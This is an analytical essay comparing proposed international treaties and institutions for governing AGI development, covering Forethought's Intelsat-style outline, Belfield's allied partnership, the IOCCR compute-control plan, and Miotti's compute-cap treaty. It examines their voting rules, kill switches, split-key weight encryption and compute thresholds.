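In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, and Washington cared most about early choices such as the type of satellite. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and, after a transition, ended COMSAT's role as manager.

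### Purpose and definitions

The preamble gives the new organisation a mandate to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". A model is safe if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it cannot help rogue actors with catastrophic plans such as making new bioweapons. A model is secure if even a state's hackers cannot steal it and nobody can realistically alter it to make it unsafe. Beneficial AGI improves people's reasoning and co-operation, protects individual rights and helps people live longer, happier lives.

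The first half of the safety definition is weak because it requires tests but sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer could run many tests, get worrying results and still comply. The security definition is much stricter. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it, so the definition would rule out publishing the weights of almost any capable model, yet the outline lists releasing weights as a decision members may take. Drafters should also move the definitions from the preamble into an article, because a preamble helps courts and governments interpret a treaty but does not normally impose duties.

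The outline defines AGI as a system or collection of systems that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant people, at any level of expertise. The 2025 report on Intelsat used a less demanding definition, which required AI to match the most capable humans only at cognitive tasks. Taken literally, the new definition also covers physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and it excludes a system that could do everything but cost more than human workers. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had met the definition. The outline does not specify who would appoint this committee, although its decision could set the date for replacing the whole treaty.

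### Nine founders

Five of the founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip factories currently have no substitute for.

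The author left Taiwan off the list to improve the chances of China joining later, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some other international bodies, and perhaps pay less for its shares in exchange for providing chip factories. China is not a founder either, because the author presumes that the United States would refuse. The author admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

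The treaty text invites all other "economic areas" to join as non-founding members, naming China, the European Union and Chinese Taipei. Companies worth more than $1 trillion may also join, and other companies and individuals may buy non-voting shares. In the note, only countries vote, so drafters would have to decide whether the EU counts as a country, given that two of its members are founders. They would also have to decide whether Chinese Taipei does, which would reopen the dispute its name is meant to avoid.

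Member countries would contribute money, goods or services. In return, they would receive profits in proportion to their investment, some influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips (Nvidia's H100 or better). Rejecting an applicant that was willing to pay and follow the rules would require a two-thirds vote.

### Training above 10^27 FLOP

Forethought's author believes that most of the plan's value would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. The outline is surprisingly loose about the monopoly. In the note's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but in its detailed proposal they ban only frontier models for AI research and development. Under the treaty text, a member can instead get a licence to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's suggested cap, if the organisation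 approves and overseers can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree.

The author singles out that ability because it could set off an "intelligence explosion", the runaway progress towards superintelligence that ControlAI also wants to prevent. Another note in the series argues that an international project should restrict such dangerous abilities and encourage helpful ones, such as forecasting, though its author is unsure that developers can separate them. Separating them does look difficult, because a company could reasonably want a large model that writes excellent software, and much of AI research is writing software.

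The voting rules also have a loophole. The outline lists the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes and leaves everything else to a simple majority. The list omits approving a training run and changing the 10^27 threshold, so the United States could license an American company's run, or raise the limit for everyone, without any other government's support. Other members would find it much harder to stop an American breach, because enforcement is on the list.

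### Terms for countries outside

A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would receive a fraction of the profits, and could buy access to models that the organisation chose to make available and trade in products developed by AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a "fair share" of newly valuable resources. The outline does not define either promise. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

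Half of the reserved 10 per cent of equity would be divided equally among qualifying countries, and the other half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, each would get 0.026 per cent from the equal division. China, with roughly a sixth of the world's people, would hold a little under 0.9 per cent in all. The average founder other than the United States would hold 1.9 per cent.

*Intelsat for AGI* offers these terms because excluded countries might steal model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or resort to force. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first AGI project might be able to disarm every other military after a large enough intelligence explosion and become a world government in practice. A nuclear-armed outsider would therefore value the promise about sovereignty far more than a fraction of a per cent of the profits. But outsiders have no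 right to inspect the project, so they could not check whether members were keeping the promise.

The test of good standing also needs tighter wording. It has no time limit, so an old cyberattack could disqualify a country permanently. It is unclear whether a company's secret training run counts against the government of the country where it took place. The treaty text attaches the conditions to "members" in good standing under a heading about non-members, apparently by mistake.

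### Counting the votes

Voting rights match ownership shares in the organisation. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15, countries in good standing 10, and later buyers the remaining 23. The 15 per cent must be a joint total, since there are eight other founders and 15 per cent each would come to 120 per cent.

Fifty-two per cent is enough for every ordinary decision, and no coalition could outvote Washington. Major decisions take two-thirds. They include:

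- the choice of company to develop AGI, and whether to pass intellectual property to a company
- limits on the "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave
- deployment of a model and release of its weights
- refusal of members, and good standing
- enforcement and amendments to the treaty

If all equity votes, the United States needs another 14.7 points for a major decision. The other eight founders hold 15 points, so all nine have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. If one founder of average size dissented, the rest would need votes from outside the group.

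This changes if companies buy the 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes. Only 77 per cent of the equity would then carry votes, and the American share of them would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty to remove any protections its allies still had. It might have this power from the first day, since the organisation would sell the 23 per cent in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States would need an ally only after governments had bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is two-thirds of 78.

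The outline also leaves unclear whether the 10 per cent of shares reserved for countries in good standing carry votes. Votes are supposed to follow equity, but the outline lists influence over decisions as a benefit only members have. If the reserved shares do not carry votes, the allies' position is even weaker.

| Who holds the 23 per cent | Do the reserved shares vote? | Equity that votes | US share of votes | Other founders' share | US has two-thirds alone? |
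|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Governments | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 15.0% | No |
| Governments | No | 90 | 57.8% | 16.7% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | 19.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | 22.4% | Yes |

This is probably unintended, because the note's summary gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes. Drafters could fix it by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including the shares that cannot vote. With companies holding the 23 per cent, the United States would then need 14.7 of the 25 percentage points held by other governments. Drafters could also return to Intelsat's own rule, which works whoever buys the shares because the largest member always needed a fixed number of votes beyond its own.

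*AGI and World Government* recommends fixed voting weights for a different reason. After AGI, a country might multiply its population with digital citizens, or with children whom robots help to raise, and allocating votes by population would reward the fastest-growing state. Under the treaty text, votes would shift as the organisation sold equity, and only 5 per cent of the equity depends on population.

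### Safeguards that the treaty text leaves out

In the body of the note, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, with each founder counted once whatever its equity. The United States would therefore always need the support of five other founders. Even a united Five Eyes would need one of the four chip-supplying founders, and those four could together block any major decision. The appended treaty text omits this condition, which is the only voting rule in the plan that would protect the allies however the organisation sold its shares.

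The note also provides for kill switches in the project's data centres, accessible to the leaders of every founding country. They are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The treaty text doesn't mention them, and the note doesn't specify whether one government could use them alone. If so, New Zealand, for example, could halt the whole project during an unrelated dispute. A footnote concedes that the United States might plausibly reject the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

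In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a more exact switch as part of a rival plan. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine founders and a minimum of four messages, any six governments, but no fewer, could shut the machines down by withholding their messages.

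As a third safeguard, the project would, if technically feasible, encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to the founders so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. The note suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of dividing a secret number such as an encryption key. For a six-of-nine rule, a computer chooses a random curve (a polynomial of degree five) whose value at zero is the key, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five reveal nothing about the key because they are compatible with every possible value.

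Splitting the weights would protect them very well in storage, but less well when the model is in use. A computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a host government that controlled the building might copy them then unless the chips prevented it. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, the country the safeguard is meant to restrain. The treaty text also leaves out the split weights.

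### Chips, models and money

The treaty text places half of the compute on American territory and half on that of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is itself a founding member, so without the word "other" before "Founding Member", the text allows all of the compute to be there. The United States would get half to make the plan more attractive to Washington, and because electricity is cheaper and easier to expand there than in most of the other founding countries.

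The organisation would contract one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models and other intellectual property. Intelsat's rules were more generous to members. Contractors had to disclose inventions that arose directly from their work, and members could use them in the satellite system without paying royalties. A separate provision aimed to secure fair terms for using technology a contractor already owned. The AGI outline has no comparable provision, although a company would surely bring its own code, data and perhaps an existing model to the project. A clause that covers only new work could leave the organisation owning a model it cannot run or improve without the company's permission.

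The Forethought author wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. This would bring AGI sooner, which the author would "gladly" accept in exchange for a lead long enough for the developers to pause at critical moments, since even a few months could be hugely valuable. The author expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments could find $10 trillion for a single project, which is one reason to start soon.

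The treaty text has no budget, but its equity rules imply how costs would be divided. Founders invest in proportion to their shares, while countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10 per cent, so the holders of the other 90 per cent have to cover the whole cost. For a $1 trillion run, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other founders $167 billion and the buyers of the remaining shares $256 billion. If nobody bought those remaining shares, the founders would have to make up the difference.

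Intelsat's founders dealt with this risk in their treaty. They estimated the cost at $200 million and required a special conference if contributions would exceed $300 million. No member had to pay more than its share of the first estimate. Other members could take over an unpaid share, and the committee would then adjust the quotas, which also set each member's votes. Under a similar rule here, the United States might lose its majority if it failed to pay, but the outline does not specify whether it would.

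### An interim treaty until AGI or 2045

Like Intelsat's first treaty, the outline creates an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years after the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the committee found that AGI had arrived in 2031, the deadline would be 2036, while for any arrival after 2040 it would be 2045.

The outline postpones permanent rules to avoid fixing them for a world that nobody understands yet. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that people will design better institutions after more thought and with help from advanced AI. But the delay also affects bargaining power. The Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected a stronger one later. With AGI the American lead might grow, as Forethought acknowledged in 2025, and the United States would then have less reason to give up influence.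 Allies would be renegotiating up to five years after the United States had gained access, on territory it controlled, to the most powerful technology ever built.

For that reason the interim treaty should contain the principles of the permanent one. Intelsat's interim treaty required the later arrangements to be open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let every party contribute to general policy. The United States also had to call a conference within three months of receiving the committee's recommendations. Article XV kept the interim treaty in force until its replacement took effect, which proved useful when the negotiators missed their target of January 1970 by three years. The AGI outline has no conference, no guiding principles and no rule for a missed deadline. If its interim treaty continued past the deadline, the United States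 could keep its majority by refusing to agree to a replacement.

The definition of AGI adds to this advantage. The United States would benefit from a late declaration of AGI, and the high bar gives it defensible grounds for one, since a few expensive or physical tasks may remain hard to automate for years. If appointing the expert committee is an ordinary decision, the United States could choose its members alone.

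### Why governments might join

The United States would benefit because its allies would share the cost and supply researchers who might be reluctant to help build AGI for the United States alone. The author thinks the best American researchers would also be more willing to join an international project and accept its strict security. The United States would also get priority for scarce chips, and the countries that supply them might agree to sell the most advanced ones only to the project.

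Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a competing programme on the model of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The author also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. The author grants that much of this seems unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and that they might lose all their power. Since the plan would require so little of the United States, the threats might not have to be very credible.

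That last argument is weaker than it seems. The plan requires little of the United States because it leaves the country in control of nearly everything. The treaty text omits the safeguards that would require real concessions, and the author doubts that Washington would accept one of them, the kill switches. If the allies insisted on those safeguards, they would need credible threats after all.

US allies have more to bargain with now than in the 1960s. European governments considered building a rival satellite system then, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. Today the United States depends on foreign companies for essential steps in making chips. According to Forethought's 2025 report, this could get allies better terms but also slow negotiations. However, the founders would leave out Taiwan, whose government has perhaps the most leverage.

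Much depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or flight, the main attraction would be sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, they would accept much larger concessions and take the threats more seriously. The author thinks an international project is more likely in the second case but considers the first case more probable.

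The argument for other countries to join is that they would have almost no control over AGI, and at worst might lose all their power, if an American project or American companies developed it alone. A minority share with real protections would be better than that, but a share under the appended treaty text might not be much better, apart from the profits.

### Doubts and objections

The author calls the proposal tentative and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and published it as part of a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue. The main worries are that such an arrangement would be very unusual, that a joint bureaucracy might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and that it could concentrate power. In a footnote to the newsletter version, the author reports becoming more hesitant since the first draft. The author now thinks it more likely that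 a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the alignment problem, and both changes weaken the case for a monopoly.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 paper by other researchers at Forethought, concludes with great uncertainty that merging Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good. It argues that a single project would face no Western competitor able to expose its abuses, would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and would work more closely with the US government. China might respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights. The researchers also doubt that written checks would hold once the project had enormous power. The kill switches and split weights are the Intelsat plan's most direct answer to this doubt, and leaving them out of the treaty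 text is a serious loss because they do not rely on the United States obeying a vote.

Bostrom criticised the Intelsat model in response to Forethought's 2025 report, before the treaty outline existed. He expects a treaty organisation to take longer to set up than an ordinary company and to need very large sums from governments. He thinks AI companies would rather run their own projects than do contract work for an international one. He also points out that Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival system, Intersputnik. He would instead let one or more companies develop AGI, with shares that people and governments all over the world could buy. Investors would then have a reason to resist a government seizure.

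The 2026 outline partly meets these objections. It lets companies buy shares, and it tries to discourage rivals with a compute threshold and a trade ban. Its only provision for speed is to start with a small group, and selling shares to companies causes the problem with the voting arithmetic. Bostrom concedes that the Intelsat model has two advantages. A partnership of governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and other countries could receive profits without American tax, whereas a US company would pay most of its tax to Washington.

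A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could be reason enough to reject the project. Intelsat gave its members free access to technical information, but doing the same with model weights would be reckless. Forethought's 2025 report suggested full technical access for a few founders and limited access for everyone else. The new treaty text distinguishes founders from other members but doesn't specify who may see the weights, the code or the research.

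### Clauses still to write

The treaty text has no staff rules and creates no director, secretariat or duty of independence from governments, although someone would have to supervise the contractors. The board of governors appears only in the body of the note, which gives a seat to each country that has made more than 1 per cent of the investment. A small founder such as New Zealand might fall below that threshold. Intelsat let small investors combine their holdings and share a seat, and drafters could easily copy this.

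The outline names no headquarters and does not give the organisation legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts, own property and appear in court. Intelsat's permanent treaty, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), has an article on legal personality. An organisation meant to hire AI companies and own their models could hardly work without that status. The 1971 text also excludes military purposes from Intelsat's specialised services. The AGI outline has no such rule, so a government could use the project's models for its armed forces as long as it did not violate another country's sovereignty.

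The outline provides no court or arbitrator for disputes. Members would presumably settle an argument about enforcement or good standing by voting, which would be little help to an ally in conflict with the member that has the most votes. The outline also doesn't specify how many governments must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, though two were enough for Intelsat.

The outline also has no withdrawal clause. Intelsat members could leave on three months' notice if they paid what they owed, including a sum for future costs under existing contracts. The remaining members then absorbed their quotas. An AGI treaty would have to settle whether a departing founder keeps its equity, its part of the encrypted weights and the chips on its soil. If the United States left, at least half of the computing power would still be on its territory, and the outline would not oblige it to hand over or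 delete the models there.

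## Two coalition designs: an allied partnership and a compute-controlling organisation

Under the proposed US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI, the United States, allied democracies and Western technology companies would train the largest AI models together. Like Intelsat for AGI, it would put the United States in charge, but it would give allies no votes. The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would also begin with a coalition of willing states, perhaps only a few European ones. It would gather most frontier compute at a few monitored sites that its members could shut down. Both proposals describe institutions but include no draft treaty articles.

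### Three supports for the allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) presents the partnership as the last of four institutions that all rely on control of advanced chips. He released the paper in July 2025.

The first institution is a national regulator. A company planning a training run above roughly 10^26 FLOP would have to notify its government, and later also submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Auditors would check the largest data centres, and independent evaluators would test the model before release.

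An International AI Agency would align these national rules, monitor whether states apply them and promote access to AI's benefits. It could grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the AI agency had not found compliant. This rule copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield thinks the threat of losing access to chips would remain effective because chips go out of date quickly, so a stockpile would soon be of little use.

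Joining the chips agreement might be a condition for joining the partnership, and the agency could inspect both the partnership and anyone who received its models. But Belfield expects the agency to include US allies and exclude China. The partners would then be inspecting their own project, which would do little to reassure China.

### One decision-maker

The partnership would have a mandate to build very large computing clusters and train frontier models on the path to AGI. Belfield names the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible partners, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. He excludes China because of the risk of espionage.

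His main model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American programme that produced the F-35. Lockheed Martin leads it, with firms from partner countries as subcontractors. Partners belong to one of three tiers, depending on what they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how soon. Belfield acknowledges the programme's notorious delays and cost overruns. Junior partners also risk being expelled, as Turkey was in 2019 when the United States removed it for buying Russian air defence missiles.

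Belfield considers three voting systems: consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by contribution. He expects the US government to reject all three because each could lead to deadlock or let other members outvote it. The US government would therefore make the decisions, while allies and companies could give their views or leave. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

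This arrangement undermines much of the case for including allies. Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and several assume that more than one government would influence decisions. For example, he argues that a rival would fear a surprise attack less because Washington could not easily persuade its allies to join one in secret. But Washington would not need to persuade them if it controlled the machines and made the decisions.

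The right to leave gives some allies more power than others. Allies that supply chips or chipmaking equipment could threaten to withhold them, as they could under Intelsat for AGI. Britain and Canada would mostly contribute researchers, money and energy, which are easier to replace. Belfield also concedes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China.

Security requirements could make staffing difficult. Protection against hostile states might involve intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. Many US government facilities also require citizenship, which would exclude the allied researchers the project aims to recruit. The founding agreement would need to provide for a security clearance that all partners accept.

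### From a pilot to a near-monopoly

The partnership would start with a pilot. Governments would agree on funding and commit to buying the next generation of chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one. They would use these chips to train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two.

Belfield projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need a 5-gigawatt data centre with the computing power of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips, and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. At the 700 watts he allows for each H100, 5 gigawatts would power only about seven million, so the projection relies on later chips doing more work per watt.

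In the fourth phase, the remaining company and national projects would join. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The partnership would pass its older chips on to licensed organisations in member countries. Belfield proposes these chip rules instead of a ban on private frontier training. They would avoid a fixed FLOP limit, but the agreement would also have to cover companies such as Google that design chips for their own use.

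Members could use the models over a network, or licensed organisations in each country could hold the weights and offer access there. A compliant non-member state could buy advanced chips, and the agency would have a general duty to spread AI's benefits, but the partnership itself would owe non-members nothing. In a footnote, Belfield suggests that poorer countries might bargain for a share, as some do under the Nagoya Protocol, which covers access to genetic resources. He leaves the terms to further research.

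### Most frontier compute in a few places

The IOCCR is the central institution of the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal. The strategy builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival a decisive advantage. It also names MAGIC as a forerunner. The IOCCR would have broader control than MAGIC, covering the computers that run advanced models as well as those that train them.

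The organisation would track chips from the factory to approved sites. It would begin with today's largest training centres and gradually merge them, adding remote off-switches and perhaps devices to destroy the hardware. Research above a compute threshold would be legal only under its supervision. Governments would use the resulting models for approved purposes on monitored machines, and members would share technologies the AI invented. Later, states would regain more of the computing power under quotas that took account of population and need.

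Belfield admits that his plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms made enormous training runs less important. MSADS suggests that this is already happening, and estimates that better algorithms make a fixed stock of hardware about ten times as effective each year. That is a good reason to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them.

It also creates a problem for the IOCCR's own threshold, for which the strategy gives no figure. Suppose the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP and the organisation lowered it tenfold each year to keep pace. After three years it would be 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred chips each running at 10^15 operations a second could reach in about 12 days. Inspectors would then have to find very small groups of chips, but the claim that verification is feasible depends on large groups being hard to hide.

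### Rules from the Coal and Steel Community

The strategy models its executive on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries put those industries under common control. France proposed the Community in May 1950, and its treaty took effect in July 1952. MSADS calls for similar speed and for an executive that can make decisions without waiting for every government, with other bodies to restrain it.

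The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) created an independent executive, the High Authority, with nine members and at most two from any country. Members served six-year terms. They made decisions by majority vote and could bind companies directly. They could not take instructions from governments, or hold any interest in the coal or steel business while in office and for three years afterwards. An AI treaty could usefully apply the same ban to interests in the AI business.

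Other parts of the treaty would need more changes. A parliamentary assembly could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote, but only when censuring its annual report. An annual check is too slow for an organisation that might be about to run a dangerous system. The Council of national ministers decided most matters by a majority that had to include a state producing at least 20 per cent of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the IOCCR applied that rule to compute and the United States were the only member with at least 20 per cent, Washington could veto every ordinary decision.

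In a serious shortage, the Council could allocate coal and steel by unanimous vote. If it failed to agree, the High Authority divided supplies among the states according to consumption and exports, wherever the goods had been produced. This is a useful precedent for allocating compute without automatically favouring the country that hosts it. But the same formula would favour the heaviest users, whereas quotas under MSADS are meant to reflect population and need.

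The treaty also fills two gaps in the strategy. Governments and companies could challenge the High Authority in a court, while MSADS provides for no court. The High Authority could also finance itself with a levy of up to 1 per cent on production, or more with the Council's approval. If annual chip sales were $500 billion (an invented figure), a 1 per cent levy would raise $5 billion, which could pay for many inspectors but not for the data centres.

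The Community is weaker evidence that the leading AI powers would join. West Germany gained from membership because the treaty replaced an international authority that controlled the Ruhr's output, whereas the United States would give up control of an industry it leads.

### Ways to halt the work

Under MSADS, the IOCCR could punish violations by cutting a state off from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from much of its compute. Heavier penalties would need support from more members.

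Members could also act against the IOCCR. A large minority could vote for a pause, and about 30 per cent of members could switch off computing sites remotely. The strategy compares the power to pause with the Coal and Steel Council's power over the High Authority, but the resemblance is slight. If the High Authority failed to impose production quotas in a crisis, only a unanimous vote of the Council could force it to do so. The minority veto is a new idea and needs its own justification.

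The author wants a threshold low enough that a powerful coalition cannot protect a dangerous project, but high enough that a few states cannot abuse it. Whether 30 per cent achieves this depends on the membership. With 30 members and equal votes, nine could stop the work. The author suggests that the coalition might start with only the three Benelux countries, and then any one of them could stop it. If every country joined and votes were weighted by population, China and India together could stop it. The author also allows for a threshold above 50 per cent, which would remove the minority's veto. The strategy has no rule for switching the machines back on.

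As a last resort, a state could attack a computing site with missiles. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties. Only well-armed states would have this option, so it would protect smaller members less. It would also be very hard to write into a treaty, because the UN Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it overrides conflicting treaties. Drafters would probably have to rely on host states consenting in advance to strikes on their own territory.

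### What France, the UK and the EU could threaten or offer

Under MSADS, European countries would start the coalition. They are on better terms with the United States and China than those two are with each other, and together they control important parts of the chip supply chain. They could use this position to demand access to frontier models and better safeguards. Canada, Japan and South Korea might join next, and ideally the United States and China would too.

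France and Britain also have nuclear weapons, which the author urges them to protect against AI-assisted attack. The author also suggests that France could add land-based missiles. European states would then announce deliberately vague thresholds for intervention, such as AI automating much of AI research outside a co-operative project. They would respond first with trade restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and in the most extreme case with missile strikes, even against an ally's data centres.

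The supply chain is the more believable source of pressure. France would be risking war with a nuclear-armed ally over research it could not easily observe, and the threshold is too vague to show when that risk would be justified. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so one government might think those companies had crossed the threshold while another did not. The author calls the announcements warnings rather than threats, but is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

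Middle powers could also build models together without threatening anyone. Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool resources and divide training among themselves, which would give them a say in its oversight and pace. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends a similar partnership of "bridge powers" that would share the expensive first stage of training and specialise in reliable AI for high-value industries. Either partnership would be easier to start than the IOCCR, but American and Chinese developers could continue as before.

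### The two plans against the checklist

| Item | Allied partnership | IOCCR |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Frontier models on the path to AGI; no rule on military use | Safe advanced AI and defences against misuse; no test for "safe" |
| Exclusivity | First, perhaps sole, claim on new chips | Sole supervision above an unstated compute threshold |
| Membership and votes | US and selected allies; US decides | Open to all states; voting weights undefined |
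| Staff | US-run vetting; no numbers or appointment rules | Governments appoint leaders for fixed terms; no staff numbers |
| Compute | Clusters in the US; no agreed division of costs | Most frontier compute at one or a few sites; no budget |
| Start date | Five phases without dates | Small coalition first; no date or ratification rule |
| Exit | Partners may leave; fate of their money and model weights open | No withdrawal clause; members could disable hardware that a defector kept |

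### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Belfield expects AI development to be safer if one bloc has a lead. The United States and its allies control the most advanced chip production, so a joint project would have no close competitor and could spend more time on testing and security. He compares only Western projects, so his ranking omits a shared project with China and a general halt.

MSADS treats that lead as a danger. If Russia thought American AI might soon disable its nuclear forces, it could decide to attack data centres while it still could. Belfield recognises the problem and writes that a rival that cannot win has to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten force. He hopes that allied participation and shared safety information would steer it towards an agreement. But his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the fifth phase, when the partnership's lead would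 be largest and Washington would have least reason to make concessions. Negotiating inspection rights before the pilot would be safer.

MSADS would prevent any country from holding such a lead, but only by giving one organisation most of the compute and the best models. Its safety depends on the off-switches working and on members being willing to use them. European states would also have to threaten the kind of attack that the plan is meant to prevent.

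Forethought's plan tried to combine a monopoly with limits on any one country's power, but Forethought ranks political feasibility above both. Belfield's partnership could provide the monopoly but would leave the United States in control. The IOCCR would provide both in theory, but it would probably not be politically feasible.

The two plans are most similar in MSADS's second choice. If states have not created the IOCCR before AI automates much of AI research, MSADS would accept a US-led democratic project that paused at that point to work on alignment. Belfield's partnership has no duty to pause, but its founding agreement could add one, with a measurable trigger and a right for allies to check whether the project had reached it.

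## Draft agreements that provide no joint laboratory

The allied partnership and the IOCCR would both put the most powerful AI inside a joint project. A treaty can also restrict AI development without creating a joint laboratory. Some drafters of such treaties would leave the laboratory to later talks. Others doubt that an international body could build advanced AI safely when companies cannot.

### Miotti's compute cap

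*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out fourteen articles in legal language. It gives nobody a monopoly on advanced AI, unlike the MAGIC proposal, which Andrea Miotti had helped to put forward a month earlier, in October 2023. Finke credits the treaty text to Miotti and Akash Wasil, who had written *Taking control* together.

Article II requires each state to ban civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal if their developers followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The article also bans AGI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they need, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory.

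The ban is stricter than MAGIC's because it covers possession and use as well as development. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 under the MAGIC plan, but under Article II it would have had to withdraw the model and presumably delete the weights, and the treaty has no transition period.

One of Miotti's definitions needs repair because it counts only single-precision (32-bit) operations, while developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers that chips process faster. Read literally, the cap would miss most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. If shorter formats count, the lower threshold would cover a great deal of training, since a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would pass 10^21 FLOP in under 12 days.

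Article VI leaves a joint laboratory only as a possibility. States would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency whose main job would be to verify compliance. The agency would also research "highly powerful" AI, ultimately to learn how to control it, and would adjust both thresholds. It could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence that they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence.

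"They" could mean either the agency or the member states. If it means the agency, lifting the ban might create something close to MAGIC. The agency would also struggle to collect the evidence, because its host state would have to enforce the same cap against it. It would be studying how to control superintelligence with models trained on less than a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. A later agreement could exempt the agency, but then one body would police developers, compete with them and decide when the ban should end. The CIGI outline gave those jobs to separate institutions.

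Miotti doesn't explain why the laboratory is missing, but he had not turned against it. His introduction calls MAGIC "concrete and promising", though it describes the plan mainly as an organisation to oversee a moratorium. Postponing the agency would make the treaty quicker to conclude, and the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. However, the talks on creating the agency might never produce an agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of Miotti's models, contains a similar promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and its nuclear-armed members still have their weapons after more than fifty years.

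### The case against an exempt laboratory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has a stronger reason for leaving the laboratory out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mention a joint global project among the approaches others have proposed, but conclude that the only acceptable course is to prevent superintelligence until the risks of catastrophe have been dealt with. Their reasoning could be used to argue against exempting any laboratory from the limits.

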